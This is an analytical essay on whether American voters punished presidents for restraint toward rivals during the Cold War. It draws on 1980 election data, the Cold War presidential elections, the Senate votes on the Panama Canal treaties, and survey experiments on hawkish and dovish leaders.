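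Public support for higher defense spending fell once Reagan had delivered a build-up, and later in the decade more people began to ask for cuts. The Pentagon's budget grew by more than 6 percent a year after inflation for six years, from less than $250 billion in 1980 to almost $350 billion in 1986, according to Bartels (1994) in *The American Public's Defense Spending Preferences in the Post-Cold War Era*. Bartels attributes part of this shift in opinion to the higher level of spending rather than to a change in how much people thought the country needed. Someone who wanted a $300 billion budget would have answered "spend more" in 1980 and "spend less" in 1986.

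Congress responded strongly to public demand for defence spending in 1980. Bartels compared opinion in each district with its representative's votes on the first defence budget of Reagan's presidency, and estimated that this demand added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent. Fear of losing their seats seems to explain little of the representatives' response. Those who had won narrowly were hardly more responsive than those who had run unopposed, although this estimate is imprecise. Close contests, seats changing party and Reagan's influence on local races together accounted for less than $1 billion of the increase. Many representatives may have reacted to Iran and Afghanistan as their constituents did, or thought it their duty to follow public opinion.

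### Hawks, doves and the exit poll

On election day the *New York Times* asked people leaving the polls whether they favoured a tougher line towards the Soviet Union even if it increased the risk of war. Mason reports that a majority did and that 70 percent of them had voted for Reagan. Carter won 64 percent of those who disagreed. This difference does not by itself show that the issue won votes for Reagan.

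Take 1,000 voters and, to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 600 wanted the tougher line and that everyone chose either Reagan or Carter.

| | Voted for Reagan | Voted for Carter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a tougher line | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Did not | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Total | 564 | 436 | 1,000 |

Reagan won 36 percent of voters who did not want a tougher line. If voters who did want one had supported him at the same rate, they would have given him 216 of every 1,000 votes cast instead of 420, and he would have lost the election heavily. On this reading, the issue gained him 204 votes in every 1,000.

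But the table could look exactly the same if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Suppose 564 people were always going to vote for Reagan, because they were Republicans or were angry about prices. If about three-quarters of them also happened to be hawks, compared with about two-fifths of Carter's supporters, every number above would be the same. Republicans were already more hawkish than Democrats on average. Lenz's work also suggests that some people who had chosen Reagan for other reasons would have adopted his view of the Soviets by the time they spoke to an interviewer outside the polling station.

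Counting the votes the issue won would require knowing how the 420 would have voted if nobody had raised it, and then subtracting any of the 256 doves who stayed with Carter because of it.

Miller and Shanks could take account of party loyalty and other opinions, which was not possible with the exit poll. They kept only the issues on which people's policy preferences were related to how they voted, and getting along with Russia was one of those they dropped. Of the ANES questions, it was the closest to the one in the exit poll and to what critics meant when they called Carter soft on Moscow.

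Corbetta did find a connection, probably because he measured it differently. His index measured how closely people's positions on an issue matched whether they voted for or against their usual party. Relations with the Soviet Union scored 5.0 and defence spending 5.3, below government services at 8.1, aid to minorities at 7.4 and government help with jobs at 7.0. Defence spending had scored 13.7 in 1972. So attitudes to the Soviets probably had some effect on the vote in 1980, but they divided the two candidates' supporters less than domestic policy did.

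### How many votes defence was worth

Miller and Shanks measured both how well each factor predicted an individual's vote and how much it added to Reagan's overall lead. They separated the two because an issue can divide the candidates' supporters without giving either candidate an advantage. If the public is evenly split and each side votes accordingly, the gains and losses cancel out.

They obtained the second figure by multiplying a factor's effect on the vote, *b*, by the average voter's position on it, *m*. On defence, the average voter wanted a policy 1.33 points more hawkish than the one they thought the government had. The authors removed the part that came from party loyalty and general conservatism, which left 1.26. Each point went with a shift of 0.072 towards Reagan, on a scale where a Carter vote counts as −1 and a Reagan vote as +1. Then

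contribution = *b* × *m* = 0.072 × 1.26 ≈ 0.091

An average of 0.091 on that scale equals a lead of 9.1 percentage points. Miller and Shanks did this for every opinion in their model and added up the results by type.

| Factor | Power to predict individual votes | Points added to Reagan's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | 0.60 | −10.3 |
| Liberal or conservative outlook | 0.14 | +5.1 |
| Wish for different government policies | 0.23 | +19.7 |
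| Performance of Carter and the economy | 0.35 | +12.7 |
| Candidates' positions on the issues | 0.15 | −9.2 |
| Candidates' personal qualities | 0.27 | −2.1 |

Voters' opinions of Carter's performance predicted individual votes better than their policy preferences did, but policy preferences contributed more to Reagan's lead. The authors concluded that the wish for more conservative policies was at least as responsible for his victory as Carter's performance. Defence alone accounted for nearly half of the 19.7 points.

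This is the strongest evidence that restraint lost Carter votes, but the estimate depends a good deal on how the model is built. Bartels reports that in the version Miller and Shanks published in 1982, defence contributed 7.6 points and five domestic issues together contributed 3.2. In the 1981 paper, five domestic issues had contributed 10.6. The estimate for defence held up much better than the one for domestic issues.

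The division of Carter's lost votes between policy and performance depends most on the assumption that dissatisfaction with policy made people think he was doing a bad job, and never the reverse. Every vote lost that way is therefore attributed to policy. But if some people first decided that Carter was failing and then concluded that he must be neglecting defence, their votes belong under performance.

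Miller and Shanks defend their assumption by pointing out how little policy preferences changed. The share of the public that wanted to spend more on defence was 64 percent in January and 60 percent in October, though Carter's approval had collapsed in between. Turning against Carter evidently did not make people more hawkish. This answers the objection that Lenz's work raises well, at least for the election year itself.

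The measure also includes what people thought the government was doing, and that did change. Among those who answered both questions, the share who wanted more defence spending than they believed the government favoured rose from 61 to 69 percent during 1980. Carter was raising the defence budget at the time, so the gap would have narrowed if the public had perceived his policy accurately. Views of the candidates changed even more. Independents began the year seeing Carter as slightly closer to them on defence and ended it seeing Reagan as much closer, although the public's own preferences had barely moved. Some of the discontent over defence must have come from the campaign, or from general disappointment with Carter.

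Markus (1982), in *Political Attitudes during an Election Year*, analysed the same surveys with a simultaneous-equation model, which allows opinions and the choice of candidate to influence each other. The researcher need not assume which comes first, but must find something that affects only one of them, and few such things exist in politics.

Research on presidential approval gives foreign policy less weight than the economy. Miroslav Nincic and Barbara Hinckley studied approval ratings between 1977 and 1987. According to Mason, they found that a president's overall rating rose one point for every 1.5-point rise in approval of his economic policy or three-point rise in approval of his foreign policy. They still thought that most observers had underestimated the effect of foreign policy. They also found that the hostage crisis affected Carter's rating more among Democrats, while relations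 with the Soviet Union mattered more to Republicans and independents. The Democrats whom Carter most needed to keep were therefore reacting more to a visible failure than to his policy towards Moscow. People who disapprove of a president may still vote for him, though, if they like his opponent even less.

Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida (1989) found in *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* that foreign policy affected the vote at least as much as domestic policy, using the ANES and their own 1984 Gallup survey. They compared only foreign and domestic policy, so their finding can be true even if Carter's record on inflation outweighed both. Critics cited in Aldrich and colleagues' 2006 review argue that the ANES chose its foreign policy questions because those subjects were prominent in the campaign, which would tend to exaggerate the influence of foreign policy as a whole.

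Defence spending very probably lost Carter votes, perhaps several points' worth. The 7.6-point estimate looks generous, because it includes people whose low opinion of Carter came before their view on defence spending. Even if it is right, Reagan would still have led by about two points without the issue, instead of almost ten.

### Fear of Reagan

Some voters feared Reagan, the tougher candidate. Carter drew level in mid-October, after weeks of warning about war, mostly by winning back doubtful Democrats and independents. Mason quotes a woman in the Detroit suburbs who thought that Reagan might end the recession quickly but that "we'd be in World War III quickly" too.

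Carter had better poll ratings than Reagan on foreign policy for part of the campaign. That was unusual for a Democrat during the Cold War, and it fits poorly with the claim that voters punished Carter for weakness abroad. It suggests that many people thought Carter too weak and Reagan too dangerous, and that the balance between the two worries shifted with the news.

The gap between men's and women's votes gives a rough idea of how much support Reagan may have lost to fear of war. In an exit poll by CBS and the *New York Times*, 56 percent of men and 47 percent of women voted for him. Early analysts attributed the gap mainly to issues of war and peace. If they were right, and if women would otherwise have voted as men did, Reagan lost four or five points of the national vote. That estimate is probably too high, because his own aides soon concluded that women also differed from men over the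 economy and the welfare state, and Wirthlin, his pollster, later found that foreign policy contributed relatively little to the gap. However, the estimate leaves out any men who were afraid of a war.

These losses belong in the same tally as the votes Reagan gained from supporters of higher defence spending. A president who abandons restraint may win back some hawks, but he can no longer present his opponent as the reckless one, which was Carter's most effective argument.

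### The last week

Just before the debate on 28 October, a Gallup poll had Carter ahead by 45 to 42 percent, and a Harris poll had Reagan ahead by the same figures. A week later, Reagan won by almost ten points. In Gallup's survey after the election, 37 percent of people said they had decided in the last week of the campaign, and about one in ten on election day.

The ANES recorded the same movement. Among respondents who said before the election that they would vote, Carter led by one point. Among those who actually voted, Reagan led by five points in the same pre-election interviews, because Carter's supporters were less likely to turn out. Late switching and the choices of undecided voters then widened Reagan's lead. Some researchers suspected that television networks had discouraged Carter's supporters from voting by announcing the result while polling stations in the west were still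 open. That could explain some of the lower turnout among his supporters, but not the late switching.

The weekend before the vote also brought news that briefly made the hostages' release seem possible, but the prospect then receded. Carter wrote in his memoirs that their freedom would have assured his re-election and that a further disappointment left him little chance. The debate had taken place only days earlier, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the hostage news. Miller and Shanks thought something had clearly happened at the end of the campaign, but the ANES had spread its interviews over September and October, so they could not show what.

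In their model of the vote, Carter had considerably more support before the election than people's opinions of policy and of his record would have predicted. This surplus had disappeared in the votes people reported afterwards. The authors suggest that many voters had been unhappy with Carter for months but held back from Reagan, and finally acted on opinions they already had. If so, it was enough in the last week for Reagan to seem safe in the debate and for the hostage crisis to remind people of what had gone wrong, without anyone having to be persuaded that Carter was weak.

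The two campaigns' pollsters disagreed about whether Carter could have won. Patrick Caddell, Carter's pollster, believed that the race had been open until the final days. Wirthlin, Reagan's pollster, thought that Reagan was already winning and that only the release of the hostages could have saved Carter. Each had an interest in his version, since Caddell's made the defeat look like bad luck and Wirthlin's made the victory look like good planning. They agreed, however, that late deciders were judging Carter's record. Caddell's polling suggested that the debate and the hostage news had turned these voters' attention to it, and that many of them cared most about his management of the economy. Wirthlin too called the election a referendum on Carter's record, especially on the economy.

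## The other Cold War presidential elections

Kennedy and Reagan both accused the party in power of weakness and won, which is partly why people remember the accusation. Barry Goldwater made much the same charge in 1964 and lost by more than 22 points, but hardly anyone cites his defeat as evidence of how voters treat restrained presidents. Someone who studies only the elections that the accuser won will conclude that the charge works, so a fair test has to include all eleven elections from 1948 to 1988.

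In several of these years each side called the other weak, so the table gives the main target.

| Year | Main target of the charge | Winner | Economy | American war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | President Truman (mildly) | Truman | Growing, high inflation | None |
| 1952 | Truman's party | Eisenhower | Growing, low unemployment | Korea |
| 1956 | Challenger Stevenson | Eisenhower | Growing | None |
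| 1960 | Eisenhower's party | Kennedy | Recession | None |
| 1964 | President Johnson | Johnson | Booming | Vietnam, on a small scale |
| 1968 | Johnson's party | Nixon | Growing, inflation rising | Vietnam |
| 1972 | Challenger McGovern | Nixon | Growing strongly | Vietnam, winding down |
| 1976 | President Ford | Carter | Recovering, high unemployment | None |
| 1980 | President Carter | Reagan | Recession, very high inflation | None |
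| 1984 | Challenger Mondale | Reagan | Booming, unemployment falling | None |
| 1988 | Challenger Dukakis | Bush | Growing | None |

### What eleven elections can show

The main target lost nine of the eleven elections in the table, which fits the fear of punishment, but in four of those nine he was a challenger. These four challengers had shown no restraint in office that voters could punish, and each was running against the president's party in good economic times.

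The seven elections in which the party in power was the target are more relevant. It lost five of those seven and won all four of the others. If the charge made no difference, and the five defeats fell at random among the eleven elections, the chance of all five landing among those seven would be

C(7,5) / C(11,5) = 21 / 462 ≈ 4.5 percent

That figure depends on how one classifies the 1976 election, in which most of the attack on Ford came from within his own party. Many researchers would call the figure statistically significant as it stands, but if 1976 moves to the other group, the chance of a pattern at least this strong rises to 17.5 percent.

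Challengers are also more likely to call a president weak when he is already in trouble. A rule that ignores weakness fits the table even better: the party in power lost when the country was in recession, had high unemployment or was stuck in a war, and otherwise it won. This rule fits all eleven elections if it is applied a little loosely. The party in power won in 1984, when unemployment was nearly as high as in 1976, and in 1972, when Americans were still fighting in Vietnam. With so few elections, it is easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known.

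We therefore can't use eleven elections to estimate how many votes presidents lose by showing restraint, but one restrained president who wins easily is enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that restraint always leads to defeat.

A study of the years 1900 to 2016, described in History News Network's *Scholar*, found that the challenger's party is usually less interventionist than the president's. That pattern would be surprising if voters reliably punished restraint. However, opposing intervention abroad is different from being soft on a rival, and Kennedy, Goldwater and Reagan all campaigned as more hawkish than the president's party.

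### Korea and the promise to end a war

Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 after the Communist North invaded the South. When China joined the war, he showed restraint by refusing to extend the fighting to Chinese territory. In April 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend it. TheCollector's *The Cold War & the Rise of Superpowers* notes that dismissing the popular general hurt Truman's standing.

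The Republicans campaigned in 1952 on "Korea, Communism and Corruption". *Does Foreign Policy Really Matter?* (Hess, 1980), a survey of the campaigns from 1952 to 1976, found that communism had the least influence on voters of the three issues. The share of Americans who named Korea as the country's main problem rose from a quarter in January to more than half by late October.

On 24 October, Eisenhower promised, "I shall go to Korea." He did not say what he would do there, so the promise could appeal both to voters who wanted to win the war and to those who wanted to get out. He had also said that if there had to be a war in Korea, it should be "Asians against Asians", which was not a call for greater American effort. He won by eleven points. *Politics and Elections* reports that just after the election, 72 percent of Gallup respondents named Korea as the biggest problem he should deal with.

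The Democrats' defeat in 1952 looks more like performance voting against a costly war that seemed to have no end than punishment of Truman for fighting a limited war. In July 1953 Eisenhower accepted an armistice that left Korea divided roughly where the armies stood. This settlement should have angered voters if they had mainly objected to limited war, but Eisenhower won by an even larger margin in 1956.

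In 1956, voters again did not punish restraint. The Republicans had talked in 1952 of freeing Eastern Europe from Soviet control, but when Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary two days before the election, Eisenhower did not intervene. His opponent, Adlai Stevenson, could not easily call him weak, because Stevenson was proposing to stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Stevenson's advisers had studied the polls and told him to campaign on domestic policy, but Hess thinks he chose foreign affairs simply because they interested him more. Hess also thinks that an autumn crisis tends to help the party in power.

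### Goldwater and Vietnam

Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, had written in 1960 that the aim against communism must be "Not 'peace,' but victory." Mason points out that Republicans as well as Democrats called him dangerous. The most famous advertisement of the 1964 campaign, which the Democrats broadcast only once, showed a small girl pulling petals from a daisy, then a countdown and a nuclear explosion. President Lyndon Johnson asked audiences whom they wanted beside the hot line when Moscow called.

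Johnson protected himself against the charge of weakness before campaigning on keeping American soldiers out of the war. In August he asked Congress for open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam. Friedman's *How The “Commander-in-Chief Test” Distorts the Politics of U.S. Foreign Policy*, in The National Interest, describes this request as a way to rebut such charges. Approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam rose from 42 to 72 percent in the Harris poll. Voters were choosing between an alarming hawk and a president who had just shown that he would use force, so the 1964 result is little evidence of how they would have treated a president who had done nothing.

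Fear of Goldwater was only one reason for his defeat. The economy was booming, and Johnson had taken over less than a year before, after Kennedy's assassination. Goldwater had voted against the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and he won less than 1 percent of the black vote in Atlanta, where Nixon had won 59 percent in 1960. Still, a comparison of campaigns from 1956 to 1988 that Mason cites found that no other Democrat led his opponent by as much as Johnson did in poll ratings on foreign policy.

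Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, and by 1968 the war had badly damaged his presidency. In the New Hampshire primary that March, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, did unexpectedly well against him. Yet about three in five of McCarthy's voters thought the administration was not taking a hard enough line. They probably did not know that McCarthy was a dove, and chose him because they knew the war was going badly and he was the alternative to Johnson.

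Johnson withdrew from the race that month. His vice president, Hubert Humphrey, became the Democratic candidate and was unwilling to break openly with Johnson's war policy. Nixon accused the administration of opening a "security gap" with Moscow but avoided saying what settlement he would accept in Vietnam. Nixon won by less than a percentage point. According to Baker (2000) in *The Last Waltz?*, Page and Brody concluded that voters had little chance to choose between the two men on policy because their positions on the war were so unclear.

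### Détente wins in 1972 and nearly loses in 1976

By the 1972 election, Nixon had visited Communist China, signed the first SALT agreement with the Soviet Union and withdrawn more than 400,000 troops from Vietnam. He won 49 of the 50 states. His victory is the clearest evidence that voters do not always punish conciliation towards a rival.

Nixon had also bombed Hanoi, mined the harbour at Haiphong and sent troops into Cambodia, so nobody could easily call him timid. His opponent, George McGovern, had built his candidacy on opposing the war, and he mishandled the choice of a running mate. Voters who disliked détente had no major-party alternative to Nixon. The economy was growing too. The result shows that a president with Nixon's record could negotiate with Moscow and Beijing and still win re-election, but not that voters rewarded him for negotiating.

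Some conservatives did try to punish Nixon for détente. John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman from Ohio, ran against him for the party's nomination to protest détente and the opening to China, but did not win a single primary. Four years later, Reagan ran against President Gerald Ford with a similar message and almost won the nomination. Reagan was far better known than Ashbrook, and by then South Vietnam had fallen and Cuban troops with Soviet weapons had helped one side win power in Angola.

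Reagan's campaign began with five straight primary losses. It ran out of money, and his manager was discussing his withdrawal with Ford's team. Then Reagan campaigned in North Carolina against talks that would give Panama control of the Panama Canal, which the United States had built and still ran. Fifteen of the state's 17 television stations carried a half-hour speech in which he stressed the canal, according to Clymer (2008), in *Former NYT reporter claims fight over Panama Canal remade American politics*. Reagan won the state and stayed in the race until the convention. Mason writes that Reagan's attacks on détente energised Republican supporters more than any other issue.

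Ford moved toward Reagan's position before most Republican primary voters had voted. In March he announced that he would stop using the word "détente" and would speak of "peace through strength", which Reagan later took as his own slogan. He let the SALT II talks stall until after the election, although the Pentagon's objections had also delayed them. At the convention his side accepted a platform passage on "morality in foreign policy" that plainly rebuked his own secretary of state, Henry Kissinger. Ford won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070.

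Only 4 percent of Americans named a foreign or defence issue as the country's most important problem in 1976, according to figures in Baker. But Republican primary voters cared a great deal about foreign policy, so President Ford nearly lost the nomination over the charge of weakness.

Ford then hurt himself by denying, in a debate with Carter, that the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe. In polls cited in Hess's article, 44 percent of viewers thought immediately after the debate that Ford had done better, and 35 percent preferred Carter. By the next evening, after a day of news coverage of the mistake, 61 percent preferred Carter. Many people had evidently not noticed the error until journalists pointed it out. Ford lost the election by two points, though the Watergate scandal that had brought down Nixon probably hurt him more than his remark about Eastern Europe.

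### Reagan's talks and Dukakis's tank

Reagan spent his first three years in office building up the armed forces, and the Soviets walked out of arms talks in November 1983. In a January 1984 speech, Reagan called for a better working relationship with Moscow. In September, six weeks before the election, he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. His Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, wanted both sides to freeze their nuclear arsenals and had criticised Reagan for never meeting a Soviet leader. Reagan's change of tone made that criticism less effective.

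Public opinion was moving the same way, and Mason notes that fewer Americans now believed the Soviets were militarily superior. But voters still saw Reagan as much more hawkish than Mondale. In ANES data that Baker reports, respondents placed the two candidates about 2.2 points apart on seven-point foreign and defence scales, slightly further apart than Reagan and Carter in 1980. Reagan's talks with the Soviets clearly did not lose him the election, but he won 49 states during an economic boom, so nobody can say how many votes, if any, the talks gained him.

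In 1988 Michael Dukakis, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, opposed several new weapons and Reagan's planned missile shield. To show he was serious about defence, he rode in a tank at a factory in Michigan, wearing a large helmet. George Bush, Reagan's vice president, used footage of the ride in an advertisement about the weapons Dukakis opposed, and won the election by almost eight points.

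Defence does not seem to have separated the candidates especially sharply in 1988, despite Dukakis's famous mistake of riding in a tank. In the ANES, voters placed the two candidates 1.5 points apart on the foreign and defence scales, compared with 2.1 in 1980. Voters who chose Bush over Dukakis were hardly voting against agreements with Moscow, since Bush was running on a record that included arms control. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched medium-range missiles.

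Dukakis may still have lost votes because he looked weak. *Foreign Policy at the Ballot Box* (2010), which covers the elections from 1980 to 2004, found that voters punish candidates they see as dovish when the country feels threatened. This supports the idea that candidates had reason to fear looking weak, though the Soviet threat was receding by 1988. The study also found that voters' views on foreign policy affected their opinion of Republican candidates much more than their opinion of Democrats.

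### When foreign policy affected the vote

In 1985, Stephen Hess and the political scientist Michael Nelson published a broader assessment of the nine elections from 1952 to 1984. They separated dominance, how much foreign policy filled the campaign, from decisiveness, how much it affected voters' choices. Candidates gave foreign policy a great deal of attention in almost every election, but Hess and Nelson concluded that it had played "a significant role in the electorate's decision process" only in 1952, 1972 and 1980. Mason, who quotes this test, adds that other issues could still matter more in those years, so foreign policy did not necessarily decide who won them.

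Baker compares the different lists that other scholars have drawn up. A 1975 study by Kagay and Caldeira found a significant effect in 1972, small effects in 1952 and 1956, and almost none in the elections between. Aldrich and colleagues looked at how much the candidates emphasised foreign policy and how far apart they stood on it. They concluded that it was important in 1972, 1980 and 1984 but not in 1976. James Sundquist dissents on 1960. He studied people who had switched parties since 1956 and ranked the missile gap as the Democrats' second most helpful issue, after unemployment.

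Foreign policy can help decide an election without voters demanding a harder line. All three lists include 1972, when Nixon won by a landslide after pursuing détente. In 1952, the other early case on Hess and Nelson's list, Eisenhower won after promising to do something about the unpopular Korean War. Only 1980 looks much like punishment for restraint, and by then Carter had become tougher, and inflation and the hostage crisis were also hurting him.

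Public concern about foreign affairs is an even weaker guide. In an interview published as *Politics ’08 and Foreign Policy* (Pesci 2008), the political scientist Douglas Foyle said that foreign policy was voters' first or second most important issue from 1948 until 1992. That is hard to reconcile with the 4 percent who named it in 1976. Even where Foyle is right, we cannot tell from concern alone which candidate it helped.

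### The senators who gave up the canal

Congress offers more cases than the presidency. In September 1977 Carter signed two treaties with Panama. One would transfer the canal by the end of 1999, and the other gave the United States a permanent right to protect the canal's neutrality. A poll that month found 23 percent of Americans in favour and 50 percent against, and critics accused Carter of appeasement, according to CFR's *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties*. The treaties are an imperfect example of restraint because Panama was not a rival power, but they drew the same charge of weakness, and every senator had to vote on them in public.

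The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32 in the spring of 1978, one more than the two-thirds it needed. Democrats voted 52 to 9 in favour, Republicans voted 22 to 16 against, and one independent was also opposed (Fascinating Politics, *Jimmy Carter’s Most Controversial Achievement*). Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who led the debate for the treaties, told his colleagues that every senator knew approval would be unpopular (Congressional Record, 1978), and he lost his seat in 1980.

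Matching the final roll call with the next two rounds of Senate elections gives the following results. Defeats include those in party primaries.

| Senators who sought re-election in 1978 or 1980 | Ran | Lost | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who voted for the treaties | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| Republicans who voted for them | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Democrats who voted against | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Republicans who voted against | 11 | 1 | 9% |
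| All who voted for | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| All who voted against | 14 | 1 | 7% |

More than half of the treaties' supporters lost, compared with one in fourteen of their opponents. But most of the supporters were Democrats, who did badly across the country in 1980. Comparing senators within each party is fairer, but the numbers are then very small, as only three Democratic opponents ran again.

The supporters differed from the opponents in other ways too. *Ideology and Senate Voting on the Panama Canal Treaties* (Black, 1983) found that a senator's general ideology explained the votes better than party, region or how soon the senator faced re-election. Supporters tended to be liberals, whom conservative voters had many reasons to reject. The Republican Clifford Case, for example, lost his primary in New Jersey to a campaigner for tax cuts. Another Republican supporter, Edward Brooke of Massachusetts,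 lost to a liberal Democrat after a scandal over his finances, so voters were hardly punishing him for being soft.

Senators were already losing at a high rate before the treaties. Figures in Ascik's *The Role of Campaign Contributions in the 1980 U.S. Senate Elections* show that five Democratic senators lost general elections in 1976. Five lost in 1978, after the treaty votes, and nine in 1980.

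Estimates of how many defeats the canal caused range from two to five, or between 7 and 17 percent of the Democratic treaty supporters who ran again. Clymer, a former *New York Times* reporter who wrote a book on the subject, argues that it provided the margin in five Democratic defeats, enough to give Reagan a Republican Senate. Mason reports that it seemed significant in only two, those of Thomas McIntyre in New Hampshire and Robert Morgan in North Carolina. Both lost narrowly, so the canal could plausibly have decided their races. It is much less likely to explain William Hathaway's defeat in Maine, by more than 22 points. Even a sympathetic review of Clymer's book, the Washington Examiner's *A Man, A Plan …*, accepts that these campaigns were often about much more than the treaties.

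Counting defeats could also understate the danger, because some senators avoided it by voting no. Jennings Randolph, a West Virginia Democrat facing a hard race, was one of three or four senators who would have supported the treaties only if their votes had been needed. He voted no and narrowly won re-election. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, helped get the treaties approved and still won re-election comfortably in Tennessee that November. But according to Fascinating Politics, his role ended his hopes of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

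## Surveys and experiments on strength and conciliation, 2018 to 2025

Nobody can rerun the 1980 election with a more hawkish Carter, but researchers can approximate this on a small scale with survey experiments. They describe a leader to a sample of people, vary one detail at random, such as whether the leader withdrew troops, and compare the answers. Because chance decides who reads which version, the detail must have caused any difference too large to be luck.

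Political scientists have recently used such experiments, along with older election surveys, to study two possible benefits of being a hawk. They have found that candidates who seem more hawkish gain votes because they look stronger (the ballot advantage), and that the public accepts conciliation more readily from a hawk than from a dove (the peacemaking advantage). Researchers call both "the hawk's advantage", which is confusing because the first gives candidates a reason to sound tough, while the second gives tough leaders room to compromise.

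### How an unpopular policy can help a candidate

In the issue-voting model, a candidate who moves away from what most voters want loses support. Friedman argues that voters also treat a policy position as evidence about the person who holds it. Presidents spend much of their time on crises that never came up in the campaign, such as Korea for Truman and the Iran hostages for Carter. Candidates would be foolish to publish a plan even for a crisis they can foresee, because the foreign adversary would read it too. Voters therefore have good reason to ask what kind of person would be in charge. A promise to buy more weapons, or to concede less in negotiations, suggests someone who will not back down. Voters can see the candidate as strong even if they think the weapons are a waste of money.

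Doves can also claim strength. Joe Biden presented the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan as proof that he could make hard decisions. George W. Bush could say much the same about staying in Iraq, but Friedman argues that Bush did not also have to answer the charge of backing down.

The seven-point scale for defence spending helps to separate Friedman's argument from issue voting. Suppose two voters place themselves at 4, but one places the candidates at 3 and 5 and the other places them at 1 and 7. Each voter is equally far from both candidates, so the issue-voting model predicts that neither will have a preference. If Friedman is right, both should lean towards the hawk, and the voter who sees the wider gap should lean further.

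### Strength and votes, 1980 to 2008

Friedman looked for this pattern in the ANES surveys from 1980 to 2008, in which 8,480 people placed themselves and the candidates on defence spending and rated the candidates' personal qualities on four-point scales. The median voter wanted a slight increase in spending in 1980 and about the same level in every other election. Yet people who saw a difference between the candidates rated the more hawkish one 0.34 points higher for strength, on average.

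That gap also reflects everything else that made the hawkish candidates seem strong, so Friedman controlled for party, ideology, sex, race, incumbency, the year, and how closely each voter agreed with the candidates on defence. With these controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference a voter saw between the candidates, or about 1.6 points on the scale, was associated with a 0.07-point increase in the hawk's lead on strength. A one-standard-deviation shift in party loyalty was associated with a change of 0.51 points, about seven times as much, though Friedman describes the two figures as "in the same ballpark". On this estimate, the average perceived difference of 2.3 points between the candidates would account for only 0.10 points of strength, less than a third of the original gap.

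The effect was fairly specific to strength. Candidates who seemed more hawkish did not reliably seem more decent, compassionate or knowledgeable. They did seem more moral, but mostly because of how people saw Bush in 2004. If voters had simply been giving high marks to a candidate they already preferred, all of these ratings should have risen.

People were also more likely to vote for the candidate they saw as more hawkish, even after Friedman controlled for their own views on spending. He used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through an intermediate step, and found that perceived strength accounted for 49 percent of the ballot advantage. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 242 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent because a hawkish candidate might gain votes by looking strong but lose some of them by looking heartless.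 The estimate for compassion was −18 percent, which is consistent with such a loss.

Friedman adds that no other trait could plausibly explain more than 13 percent. But his interval for decency runs from −222 to 195 percent, so the data don't rule out a larger share for that trait.

Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing outside the model affected both a voter's rating of a candidate's strength and their vote. Someone who turned to Reagan because of inflation could easily have started to see him as a strong leader afterwards. Friedman replies that voters who rationalise tend to adopt their candidate's policies, which should make it harder to find evidence that an unpopular position won votes. That is a fair answer about policy preferences, but voters can also rate a candidate as stronger because they have already chosen him.

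### An experiment with invented candidates

Friedman ran an online experiment with 1,000 Americans in spring 2021 to test whether hawkish positions make candidates look strong. Each participant read about two imaginary presidential candidates, one at a time. Each profile gave the candidate's party, sex and experience, and five positions drawn at random from a list of 52 on 26 issues. A candidate might support leaving Afghanistan, cutting military spending and tightening sanctions on Russia.

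Respondents then judged how likely the candidate was to promote American interests vigorously and how likely to back down from an adversary's challenge. Friedman averaged the two answers into a strength score on a four-point scale. He separately asked respondents how much they agreed with the candidate's positions.

Each extra hawkish position raised a candidate's strength score by 0.08 points. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than candidates with five dovish ones, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Respondents' agreement with the candidates hardly changed. On Afghanistan, candidates who wanted to keep troops there scored 0.20 points higher for strength, although respondents seemed to agree with them slightly less. Hawkish positions raised the score on all 26 issues, among both Democrats and Republicans, and among people who knew a lot about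 foreign policy and people who knew little. Black respondents did not consistently associate hawkishness with strength, but there were too few of them to tell whether they differed from other respondents.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the ANES surveys, but part of the result comes from the questions. Asking whether someone who would keep troops in Afghanistan is likely to back down is close to asking whether that person is a hawk.

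Most importantly, Friedman measured the candidates' image but didn't ask people whom they would vote for or whether they thought a candidate might start a war. Someone who rated the most hawkish candidate as strong might also have feared that candidate, as some voters feared Reagan in 1980.

### Who pays for conciliation

Friedman studied what candidates gain by sounding hawkish. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used a series of experiments on American voters to study what presidents lose by making peace. Mattes and Weeks (2018) had described one of these experiments, a survey of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017, for general readers.

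The respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. Mattes and Weeks randomly varied whether Richards had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. They told half of the sample that he had removed American troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half that he had left things as they were. Respondents said whether they approved of his job performance, then learned how China had reacted and answered again.

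| Reputation | Increase in disapproval after conciliating | If China responded with friendship | If China took advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 35 points | Still lost approval | Lost the most approval |
| Hawk | 12 points | Gained approval | Lost less approval |

Each row compares a president who changed policy with one of the same reputation who did not. Mattes and Weeks estimate the peacemaking advantage at 23 points, the difference between 35 and 12.

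This is some of the most direct evidence that Americans punish restraint towards a rival. It goes further than Colaresi's finding about unreciprocated cooperation because the dove lost approval even when China responded well, so people were not judging him by results alone.

The 23 points measure how much more a dove loses than a hawk by conciliating, not whether hawks are more popular than doves. Either would have avoided the loss by leaving the troops where they were.

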